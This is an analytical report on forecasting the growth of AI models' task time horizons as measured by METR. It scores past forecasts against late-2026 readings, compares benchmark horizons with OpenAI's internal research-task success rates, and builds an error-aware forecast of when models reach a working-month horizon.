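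### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In late 2025, one of METR's researchers informally asked colleagues to forecast the longest time horizon at the end of 2026. The longest published so far was 2 hours 42 minutes. On average, twelve people gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives an implied median forecast of about 22 hours. One commenter objected that this was far above the trend. The staff also gave only about a 60% chance that METR would have a comparable measurement to report, because it had so few tasks longer than eight hours.

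On 14 January 2026, Cotra made a similar forecast, which she later discussed as a METR employee. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her median higher because growth might have sped up.

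Cotra's median forecast implies that the time horizon doubles every 5.7 months from Claude Opus 4.5's level, and her 80th percentile implies a doubling every 4.3 months. Two weeks after her forecast, METR published TH1.1, which used a new suite and gave a central estimate of 4.3 months for the doubling time since 2023. Cotra had given only a 20% chance to a pace faster than that.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 three weeks after Cotra's forecast. METR first estimated its time horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected this to 12. A steady path to Cotra's median would have reached 6.4 hours by then, so the model was ahead by a factor of 1.9, or about five months. That 6.4 hours was still within METR's interval for the model. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she found it implausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. In March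 she guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Growing from 12 hours to 100 by then would require a doubling every three and a half months.

Even people who predicted the reading for Claude Opus 4.6 after its release missed by a similar factor. An informal online poll, taken before METR published its results, gave average predictions of 7.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The corrected reading for Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.5 times the poll's average. GPT-5.3-Codex turned out to have a shorter time horizon than its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Both models already existed, so these errors came from not knowing how the models would score on one particular set of tasks, rather than from misjudging the future pace of progress.

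The best evidence on where the frontier stood in late 2026 is a report of METR's November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the frontier has passed both thresholds in the METR poll and reached Cotra's 80th percentile with about six weeks of the year left.

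The poll then scores rather poorly. It gave probabilities of 68% and 29% to two events that both happened. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), is therefore 0.30. Lower is better, and answering 50% to both questions would have scored 0.25. But two questions about the same number are weak evidence of anyone's skill. The staff also meant a measurement like the existing one, whereas the November figure comes partly from the new tasks in TH2.

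### A forecaster who revised in the wrong direction

Early in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw fairly strong arguments that AI would progress very fast that year because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Such progress could have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. When GPT-5 came out with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, he forecast slower progress. He thought the faster growth of 2025 might have been a one-time jump with o3, followed by a return to roughly the earlier pace.

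Greenblatt then expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years, which would bring them to two working weeks around the start of 2028. He also cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

A 170-day doubling time, applied to the original time-horizon estimate for GPT-5, predicts a horizon of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The measured horizon was 12 hours, which is 2.5 times the forecast and more than seven months ahead of the trend. About half of this error, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the change of task suite in TH1.1, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 to 3.6 hours. Starting from 3.6 hours, the forecast is 7.5 hours, and the measured horizon is 1.6 times that.

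His update was reasonable given what he knew, which was one disappointing model, a record of about six years and a plausible explanation for the recent speed-up. Within six months, the next two record-setting Claude models shifted the evidence the other way. Cotra may have made the same mistake in the opposite direction in March 2026, when she revised her guess to more than 100 hours after a single surprisingly high reading. In the random-walk model, both forecasters treated a recent shock partly as evidence about the drift, but a few months of data provide very little information about drift.

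### The faster curve in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with a time-horizon curve that rose much faster than METR's line. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, later checked this and other predictions against what happened in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, across all the quantitative predictions, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

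The result for time horizons depends on which forecast curve is used for comparison. Progress in the 80% time horizon was 0.66 times as fast as on the curve in the published graph, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a central path from the underlying model, chosen from the paths that reach a superhuman programmer in March 2027. Both figures account for METR's change to TH1.1.

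The AI Futures Project discloses both results, but the more favourable one is weak evidence of forecasting skill because the model could produce many paths and the project graded one that was not on the published chart. When GPT-5 fell far short of the published curve, a member of the project replied in tdo's thread that the curve was a simplified version of the model and that his own median forecast had been slower. Readers who relied on the published chart would have expected much longer time horizons than METR found.

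The same central path also forecasts an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026. That now looks too high by a factof at least three, and probably much more, because the 50% time horizon, which is always longer than the 80% one, had reached only about one working week in November 2026. The path matched 2025 well but was a poor guide to the next year, as can easily happen with a curve that bends upward.

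The overall score of 0.65 also depends on how the graders combined the predictions. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84.

### How forecasters did on other AI benchmarks

*AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real open-source software. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score only reached 74.5%. People outside the project also guessed too high in a survey by AI Digest, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses. They expected 88% by the end of 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, but the actual figure was 81%.

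The recent trend on SWE-bench Verified would have encouraged optimistic forecasts. Kwa and colleagues applied METR's method to the benchmark and found that time horizons had doubled about every 70 days up to the end of 2024, twice as fast as on METR's tasks over the same period. They suspected that the estimated times for the benchmark's easier tasks were too short, which would exaggerate growth. Scores also can't exceed 100%, and the last unsolved tasks may be unusually hard or faulty.

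The survey's respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about a factor of two, although they were too optimistic about a benchmark in the same year. A general tendency to underrate AI therefore does not describe them well.

Over longer lead times, forecasters have underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions about world events. It asked them to forecast AI scores in mid-2025 on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). In 2025, the institute found that superforecasters had given the results that models achieved probabilities of only 9% on MATH, 7% on MMLU and 20% on QuALITY. The experts did better, with 21%, 25% and 44%.

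Both groups were even further off about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and experts gave 9%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Participants answered these questions about three years ahead, many of them before ChatGPT came out. The results show that people with general forecasting skill can still make large errors about AI, but they don't show what the same people would have predicted if they had seen METR's chart.

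### Did it pay to trust the line?

Forecasts from January 2026 are a fairer test of straight-line extrapolation than those from March 2025, because METR had by then published three different doubling times, none of them based on 2026 models. Each can be used to extend the trend from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published their update. The doubling time for the whole record (197 days) gives 19 hours, the one since 2023 (131 days) gives 36 hours, and the one since 2024 (89 days) gives 89 hours. The next table compares these with the other forecasts, taking 40 hours as the outcome.

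| Forecast | Made in | Forecast (hours) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 8 | 5.1-fold too low |
| Greenblatt's 170-day doublings from GPT-5 | August 2025 | 16 | 2.6-fold too low |
| METR staff, interpolated median | Late 2025 | 22 | 1.8-fold too low |
| Cotra's median | January 2026 | 24 | 1.7-fold too low |
| METR's slope since 2019 | January 2026 | 19 | 2.1-fold too low |
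| METR's slope since 2023 | January 2026 | 36 | 1.1-fold too low |
| METR's slope since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 | 2.2-fold too high |
| Cotra's revised guess | March 2026 | More than 100 | At least 2.5-fold too high |

The staff poll and both of Cotra's forecasts are for the end of December. At the recent pace, the frontier would grow by about another 30% by then, which would make her first forecast look slightly less accurate and her second slightly more accurate.

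An outcome of "about a working week" is too rough to rank forecasts that differ by less than a factor of two. If the true figure on a comparable set of tasks were 20 hours, the first forecasts by the METR staff and Cotra would have been nearly right. If it were 80 hours, METR's steepest slope would have been the most accurate. In either case, the original seven-month line is too low and Cotra's revised guess is too high.

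People who expected exponential growth to continue did better than people who expected it to fade soon. One commenter in tdo's thread had predicted that growth would soon flatten into an S-curve, and cited Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 113 minutes as support, while acknowledging that a single measurement could mislead. Another had expected models to fall behind even the slower trend before they reached tasks of 8 to 16 hours. But Claude Opus 4.5 more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon within two months, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, was well ahead of the slower trend.

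Forecasts that stayed close to the long-run slope were all too low, and those that allowed for some speed-up were more accurate. But the steepest recent slope and the curve in *AI 2027* gave forecasts that were too high. The best result came from a slope fitted to about three years of data. Farmer and Lafond found that the longest available record gave the best forecasts for other technologies. The AI record so far suggests the opposite, but one change of pace is enough to produce that result, and we know which window worked best only because we have seen the outcome.

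The forecasts also had different lead times, which makes them harder to rank. The March 2025 line extrapolated over 20 months, while the January 2026 slopes extrapolated over only ten and started from a newer model. The later forecasters knew about o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some of their advantage came from this information and some perhaps from better judgment, but there are too few forecasts to tell how much each contributed.

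The long-run trend line has also consistently underestimated task horizons since March 2025, but a single burst of progress that permanently raised them could explain that. Unless the growth rate has also changed, a forecaster who restarts the line from the latest model and adds an allowance for past misses will count that burst twice.

For much of 2026, METR could not tell whether frontier models were on the trend line. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described TH1.1 as nearly saturated within weeks of its release. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR judged the model roughly on trend, using information from Anthropic and, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, the trend itself. The judgment therefore cannot count as a successful forecast.

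The longest-range forecasts can't be checked yet. By extending the seven-month doubling trend, Kwa and colleagues forecast a time horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach one working month in mid-2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in early 2028 if it returned to doubling every seven months. Even the later date is slightly before the start of the forecast range.

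## What data from real work say

On METR's tasks, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about a working week. Inside OpenAI, agents working without help finish fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Someone who extended METR's trend line could therefore predict benchmark results correctly and still greatly overestimate what companies can leave to AI.

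### Research tasks at OpenAI

The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a report on how coding agents affect the company's research. Its researchers had given agents the tasks in the course of their work, so nobody had adapted them for a test. OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and estimated the share that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two ranges of task length.

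| Estimated human time | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers decide which tasks to give to agents, and their choices can change as models improve. If they learn which tasks agents are good at and mostly assign those tasks, success rates rise even when ability doesn't. If they respond to a better model by giving it harder tasks of the same length, success rates understate its progress. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

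Success rates also depend on what counts as success. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that OpenAI's previous report, in September, left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts. In that report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention, so the success rate with those tasks included is more than double the unaided rate. This helps explain why OpenAI sounded more optimistic in September. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) relays OpenAI's statement that agents could handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

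To compare OpenAI's rates with METR's, we can draw METR's success curve through the two bands, using their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours. On this curve, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% time horizon, t is the task length and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months METR reports for its own tasks but faster than the seven months it originally reported. If the benchmark horizon was about 40 hours in November, it was about 18 times the October horizon from OpenAI's data.

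The same curves give an 80% time horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, a doubling time of 19 months. This result is much less certain, because it relies on extending the curves from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, that month's 80% time horizon would have been 28 minutes and the doubling time six months, but the 50% time horizon would hardly have changed.

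Success also depends on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models for users. The odds of success differ by a factor of 11. If the two kinds of task took people equally long, that would correspond to an 11-fold difference in time horizon on the March curve and a 39-fold difference on the flatter October one. The differences within one company's research are therefore about as large as the gap between the benchmark and real work.

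### Naam's comparison

The technology writer Ramez Naam made the best-known argument from these data. The introduction to his *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) credits him with predicting the boom in solar power and batteries long before most people did. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compares 80% time horizons on real work with those implied by benchmarks, using OpenAI's data and figures that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

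METR has not measured every recent model, so Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons. For the same models, the converted 80% time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The curve in *AI 2027* was further off, by a factor of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the real-work time horizon at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google. These ratios imply real-work time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, close to the 16 minutes from the rough curve above. But roughly a factor of four in each ratio comes from comparing the best model anywhere with the models that OpenAI and Google were using. Only the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps compare a model's benchmark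 performance with its own performance at work.

He attributes this to benchmark designers' need for tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut problems over messy real jobs. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, which it considers easier to verify. He and OpenAI disagree about what the difference means.

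Naam also argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% time horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the benchmark's slope doesn't hold for real work, and forecasts that use it will have larger errors the further ahead they go.

### Whether the objections close the gap

One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. This is a serious problem for his largest figure. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the frontier time horizon would have had to double every 46 days, more than twice as fast as METR's latest estimate.

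The smaller ratios do not depend on the index. METR's 50% time horizons have been from 4 times (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 10 times (Claude Opus 4.6) as long as its 80% time horizons. A model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours should therefore have an 80% time horizon of 4 to 10 hours. That is 20 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, a range that includes both of Naam's same-model ratios.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing comparable data on its own work. But a lead would raise Anthropic's time horizons on benchmarks as well as at work. It would close the gap between the two only if Anthropic's models were also unusually good at turning benchmark ability into useful work, and no public data show whether they are.

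Even a large lead for Anthropic would not bring real work up to the benchmark level that Naam calculates for OpenAI's models. Closing that 33-fold gap would take five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast as before for a year. If that put the company a full year ahead, with no competitor speeding up at all, its lead would be tenfold at the recent pace, which would still leave a gap of about threefold.

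The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault on a machine it cannot reach, or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. If a share q of tasks is impossible at every length, the success rate becomes

P(success) = (1 − q) × σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

With q at 20%, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, so the measured 80% time horizon would be a poor measure of its ability. The table applies this formula to OpenAI's March and October rates and shows the time horizons on the possible tasks.

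| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 60 minutes to 3.0 hours | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 72 minutes to 4.1 hours | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 minutes | 6 months |

If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, the 80% time horizon in October is 2.7 times as long as it seems, and Naam's 33-fold gap shrinks to about 12-fold. Growth is affected even more, with the 50% time horizon doubling nearly as fast as it does on METR's benchmark and most of the apparent slowness in the 80% horizon's growth disappearing. The evidence that the gap is growing is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it exists.

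Impossible tasks cannot account for the whole gap, however. Naam's same-model ratio implies an 80% time horizon of about 6.6 hours on the benchmark. An agent that did equally well on OpenAI's possible tasks would complete more than 80% of those lasting 5.7 hours. The actual completion rate for all tasks of that length was only 35%, so under that assumption fewer than 44% of them could be possible. But agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so at least 46% of those were possible. The objection would work only if impossible tasks were more common in the longer band and made up more than half of what researchers assigned there.

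Part of the remaining gap may come from how people estimate human time. METR bases its task lengths on newcomers to a project, while OpenAI may base its estimates on researchers who know the project well. If such a researcher works three times as fast as a newcomer, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would count as 36 minutes on METR's scale. If 20% of the tasks are also impossible, the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about fourfold. Neither assumption is based on a measurement, but both are plausible enough to treat 33-fold as in the upper part of a range rather than as the best estimate.

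### Messy tasks and whole results

METR found signs of the gap in its own data before OpenAI published any data. In METR's March 2025 paper, agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But their success rates rose at a similar pace on both, which suggests that messiness lowers success rates without slowing their improvement.

METR (2025) later examined how the scoring method affects the result. In an earlier METR trial, AI tools had slowed down experienced open-source developers, even though many of their tasks were about as long as the best models' time horizons. To find out why, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large software projects in that trial. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average.

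METR first scored the model's code with automatic tests, hidden from the model, that the maintainers had written for their own solutions. The code passed 38% of the time (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points). The model's time horizon on METR's benchmark tasks was 59 minutes. With β close to 1, that predicts odds of success of 59 to 78 on a 1.3-hour task, or a 43% chance. This is close to the observed rate, so the time horizon transferred well to real tasks under this kind of scoring.

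Reviewers then read 15 of the submissions and judged that the projects could accept none of them without substantial further work. Four had passed the automatic tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three also had faults such as poor documentation and formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of those four, about a third of the time the original tasks took.

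No successes in 15 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%. If β is 1, that rate at a task length of 1.3 hours would mean a time horizon of at most 17 minutes, compared with 59 minutes on the benchmark. The gap from scoring alone would then be at least 3.5-fold, and the experiment sets no upper limit on it.

That gap probably varies a great deal between workplaces. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict rules about documentation and testing, which many software teams lack. METR also used simple agent software, and its estimates of repair time were rough judgments by people other than the maintainers. The model is from early 2025, and METR saw it make partial progress on the qualities it failed to deliver. Those qualities might improve as fast as the code itself but stay behind it.

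The gap in time horizons also doesn't translate directly into time saved. An agent that leaves a third of the work to a person has failed by the strict standard but may still be useful. Conversely, an agent can succeed at most tasks and still save little time, as one of METR's researchers explained in the January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are damaging or hard to spot. And when a better model needs help half as often, its remaining failures tend to be more complicated, so each one takes a person longer to sort out.

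### Work that needs judgment

Maintainers can check code in a few minutes, but for other work in AI research, such as choosing a new direction, it may take months to learn whether a decision was good. Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind in METR's November 2026 update. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found nothing useful in the results. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

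Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal is less favourable, saying that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. On either account, the best models are somewhere near the minimum standard for a task that METR's staff do routinely, even though the same generation of models can do a week of well-specified work on the main chart.

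Ratings like these do not yield a doubling time because the steps between them have no fixed size. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline" might be most of the progress needed to be useful, or a small part of it. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. A forecaster who cares about AI research as a whole, rather than just its coding, has no measured trend to extend for the part that requires judgment.

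### Other kinds of work

Outside software and research, the level of the trend line can differ by far more than 33-fold. When METR applied its method to other fields, time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software. On tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. In the January 2026 note, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. Its time horizon on METR's original suite was 113 minutes.

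Growth rates looked more alike across domains than the time horizons themselves did. METR found similar exponential trends across the domains it compared, although it expects time horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Growth rates still vary between sets of tasks that look alike. For example, time horizons doubled about twice as fast on SWE-bench Verified as on METR's tasks.

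For some work, length may not predict success. METR reports that OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, and found that they did not succeed less often on the more expensive jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes. If longer jobs are no harder for AI than shorter ones, the success curve is flat, and neither the 50% time horizon nor a trend line drawn through it has a useful meaning.

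### A constant gap and a growing gap

Where a time horizon does exist, we can write the gap as a factor G by which the benchmark exceeds real work:

ln h (real work) = ln h (benchmark) − ln G

If G stays constant, real work follows a line parallel to the benchmark's, and every milestone arrives late by the same amount:

delay = doubling time × log₂ G

A 30-fold gap is 4.9 doublings, which is a delay of 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling and 34 months at seven months per doubling. Even the 100-fold gap for visual computer use would mean a delay of only two years at the recent pace. A constant gap causes a shorter delay when the benchmark trend is faster.

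If real work improves at its own rate, with a doubling time of d months against 3.6 for the benchmark, the gap itself changes:

log₂ G (after t months) = log₂ G (now) + t × (1/3.6 − 1/d)

The table starts in November 2026, with a time horizon of 40 hours on the benchmark and one-thirtieth of that, 80 minutes, on real work. It shows when each line would reach a working month, or 167 hours. The benchmark line would reach it in mid-2027.

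| Doubling time for real work | One working month at work | Gap by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (shrinking gap) | August 2028 | 13-fold |
| 3.6 months (constant gap) | End of 2028 | 30-fold |
| 5 months (growing gap) | Autumn 2029 | 200-fold |
| 7.2 months (growing gap) | Early 2031 | 3,800-fold |

The gap between benchmark scores and performance on messy work could widen, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so benchmark scores should improve faster. But companies also have a strong commercial reason to train models on the work their customers need, and AI judges that assess a whole result could supply the feedback that automatic tests don't, which would shrink the gap.

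OpenAI's seven months of data fit a doubling time for real work of five months if every task was possible, and 3.9 months if a fifth of the tasks were not. Both estimates come from the same four success rates, but in the table's calculation, their projected dates for AI reaching a time horizon of one working month on real work would be almost eight months apart.

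## How to combine the errors and state a forecast

We can roughly estimate the size of most of the errors described so far, which lets us combine them in one forecast and see which ones matter. As an example, we forecast when an AI model will reach a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, a working month, on tasks like METR's. Most of the inputs come from METR and others, but the calculation is original to this report.

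### The forecast before any errors

The forecast starts from a time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in early April 2026. This starting point is rough because METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable on the TH1.1 suite. Growing from 16 hours to 167 hours takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings. At METR's original pace of seven months per doubling, this takes about 24 months, until spring 2028. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues reported, it takes 12 months, until April 2027.

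The example uses a pace between the two, 131 days per doubling. METR estimated it in January 2026 from models released since 2023, so a forecaster could have used it in April. This pace corresponds to a drift of 1.93 a year and gives a central date of late June 2027.

### Adding the errors one at a time

With t as the lead time in years, the random-walk formula plus an error in the starting level gives

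variance of the log error = L² + K² × (t + t²/3)

L is the standard deviation of the error in the starting level, and K is the volatility. The 3 is the number of years of data, approximately, used to estimate the slope. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side of the forecast. The early date is when the top of that range reaches 167 hours, and the late date is when the bottom does.

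The example assumes an 80% chance that the starting level of 16 hours is within a factor of two of the true value, so L is ln 2 / 1.28, or 0.54. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a slightly wider 80% range, a factor of 2.3. A factor-of-two error moves the forecast date by one doubling time, or 4.3 months.

METR's 95% confidence interval for the slope, a doubling time of 107 to 161 days, adds very little error to the forecast over so short a period. But the interval assumes that the models scatter around a fixed trend line. If shocks are permanent, the t²/3 term should replace it, and the size of that term depends on the volatility.

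The time-horizon series gives a crude estimate of volatility. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These correspond to drifts of 1.21, 1.37 and 1.88 a year, so the two recent years were above the historical rate by 0.16 and 0.67. The root mean square of those two differences is about 0.5. This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only two numbers, and the true volatility could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.5.

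The relation between speed and volatility across other technologies implies a higher volatility. At a drift of 1.93, Farmer and Lafond's curve gives 0.82 and their straight line gives 1.49. The example uses 0.82, which is based on 53 technologies and is compatible with the AI data. However, this extends the curve to more than twice the speed of the fastest technology in that sample.

The remaining source of error is a break in the trend. Time horizons have had one apparent break in about seven years, the speed-up of 2024, which suggests a yearly chance of roughly one in seven. The example splits this into a 7% yearly chance that the growth rate permanently doubles and a 7% chance that it permanently halves. It assumes that at most one break occurs, and that it comes in the middle of a year.

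There are arguments for a break in either direction. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which could become a lasting upward break. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about TH1.1, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable part of spending on computing power. Any estimate of the yearly chance of a break is little more than a guess, because one break in seven years is compatible with anything from 1.5% to more than 50%.

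| Errors included | 80% range for reaching 167 hours | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Mid-February to early November 2027 | 9 months |
| Starting level and METR's interval for the slope | Early February to late November 2027 | 10 months |
| Starting level, shocks and slope error, with a volatility of 0.5 | End of December 2026 to end of February 2028 | 14 months |
| The same, with a volatility of 0.82 | November 2026 to August 2028 | 21 months |
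| The same, with trend breaks | November 2026 to October 2028 | 23 months |

The choice of volatility affects the range much more than the allowance for breaks does. With the straight line's volatility of 1.49, the range would run from September 2026 to November 2030 even without breaks. Breaks add only two months to the final range because most would come too late to affect a milestone about 15 months away. This small effect also limits the error from counting some breaks twice, since the volatility of other technologies already reflects breaks in their trends.

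### Which error matters at which lead time

The same calculation gives a range of time horizons for a fixed date. Breaks matter much more here, because the later dates leave time for a new pace to compound.

| Date | Median | 80% range without breaks | 80% range with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 110 hours | 27–450 hours | 27–490 hours |
| April 2028 | 830 hours | 99–5,900 hours | 90–9,100 hours |
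| April 2029 | 6,200 hours | 370–76,000 hours | 280–230,000 hours |

The medians include the effect of breaks. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the last range runs from less than two working months to more than 100 working years. Nobody could time people on tasks near the top of that range. A three-year forecast still shows which outcomes are unlikely, since it gives only a 10% chance that the time horizon will be below 280 hours by then. But quoting the median of three working years without the range implies far more knowledge than the data provide.

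The next table shows how much each source of error contributes to the variance, using a volatility of 0.82.

| Source of error | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 62% | 23% | 9% | 4% |
| Yearly shocks | 35% | 53% | 40% | 28% |
| Slope | 3% | 18% | 27% | 28% |
| Trend breaks | 0% | 6% | 24% | 39% |

Uncertainty about the starting level is the largest source of error for about the first five months. Future shocks are the largest source from then until about two and a half years ahead, and the chance of a break is the largest after that. With the lower volatility of 0.5, the starting level would remain the largest source for slightly more than a year.

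Better measurement therefore helps short forecasts most. If METR could measure the starting time horizon perfectly, the standard deviation of the log error would fall by 12% at one year but only 2% at three years. Both tables are based on independent shocks. If shocks carried over as strongly as in the model Farmer and Lafond used, the log error at three years would be about a fifth larger, even without breaks.

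### Comparison with METR's interval

METR's March 2025 forecast was for a date 4.3 years ahead, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The range here is almost as wide, even though its central date is less than 15 months ahead.

We can apply the same method to METR's original forecast, which started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used a doubling time of 212 days and about six years of data. At that slower pace, the curve from other technologies gives a volatility of 0.58. Even without allowing for breaks, the 80% range runs from January 2028 to November 2031, almost twice as wide as METR's.

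Allowing for breaks would move the early end of the wider range to September 2027, but METR's latest results suggest that the milestone could well come before that. An interval that reflected the full uncertainty in March 2025 would have made such an early date less surprising, though it would still have seemed unlikely.

In a note beside their results, Kwa and colleagues at METR attribute "the majority of our uncertainty" to changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results apply to real work. Their published interval leaves out both, so by their own account it covers the smaller part of the uncertainty, which people who saw only the dates would not have known.

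The paper also gives the late end of the range as mid-2031 in the introduction but mid-2030 in the discussion. This one-year difference is half the interval's stated width.

### A check against the November readings

The example uses nothing that METR published after April 2026 except the warning about readings above 16 hours, so the November update can be used to test its forecast. The median forecast for 20 November is 53 hours, with an 80% range of 17 to 167 hours. Faisal reports a result of one working week. If that again counts as 40 hours, it is 25% below the median and well inside the range.

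This only weakly supports the forecast, because the top of the range is ten times the bottom. Starting from 16 hours, the seven-month pace gives 34 hours and the 3.6-month pace gives 67, so the test hardly distinguishes between them. Seven months is also too short to measure the pace well when the starting level is so uncertain. Growth from 16 hours to 40 implies a doubling every 5.6 months, but if Claude Mythos Preview's true time horizon was 8 hours, the doubling time was 3.2 months, and if it was 32 hours, the doubling time was almost two years.

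The forecast can now restart from 40 hours, with 2.1 doublings left. With the other assumptions unchanged, the central date moves from June to August 2027, and the 80% range becomes late February 2027 to mid-August 2028. The range narrows from 23 months to 18, mainly because the milestone is closer.

### Stating the forecast

A complete statement of the updated forecast takes three sentences:

*On well-specified software and research tasks like those in METR's TH2 suite, the best public AI model will first reach a 50% time horizon of 167 hours between late February 2027 and mid-August 2028, with 80% probability and a central date of August 2027. This includes a 7% chance each year that growth permanently doubles and a 7% chance that it permanently halves. It does not predict when AI will be able to do a month of ordinary work.*

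The statement specifies the task suite because the choice of suite affects the result. When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, which is equal to almost three months of growth at the pace used here. The statement also specifies the success rate because METR's 80% time horizons have been 4 to 10 times shorter than its 50% ones. At that same pace, the 80% line would reach 167 hours about 9 to 14 months after the 50% line.

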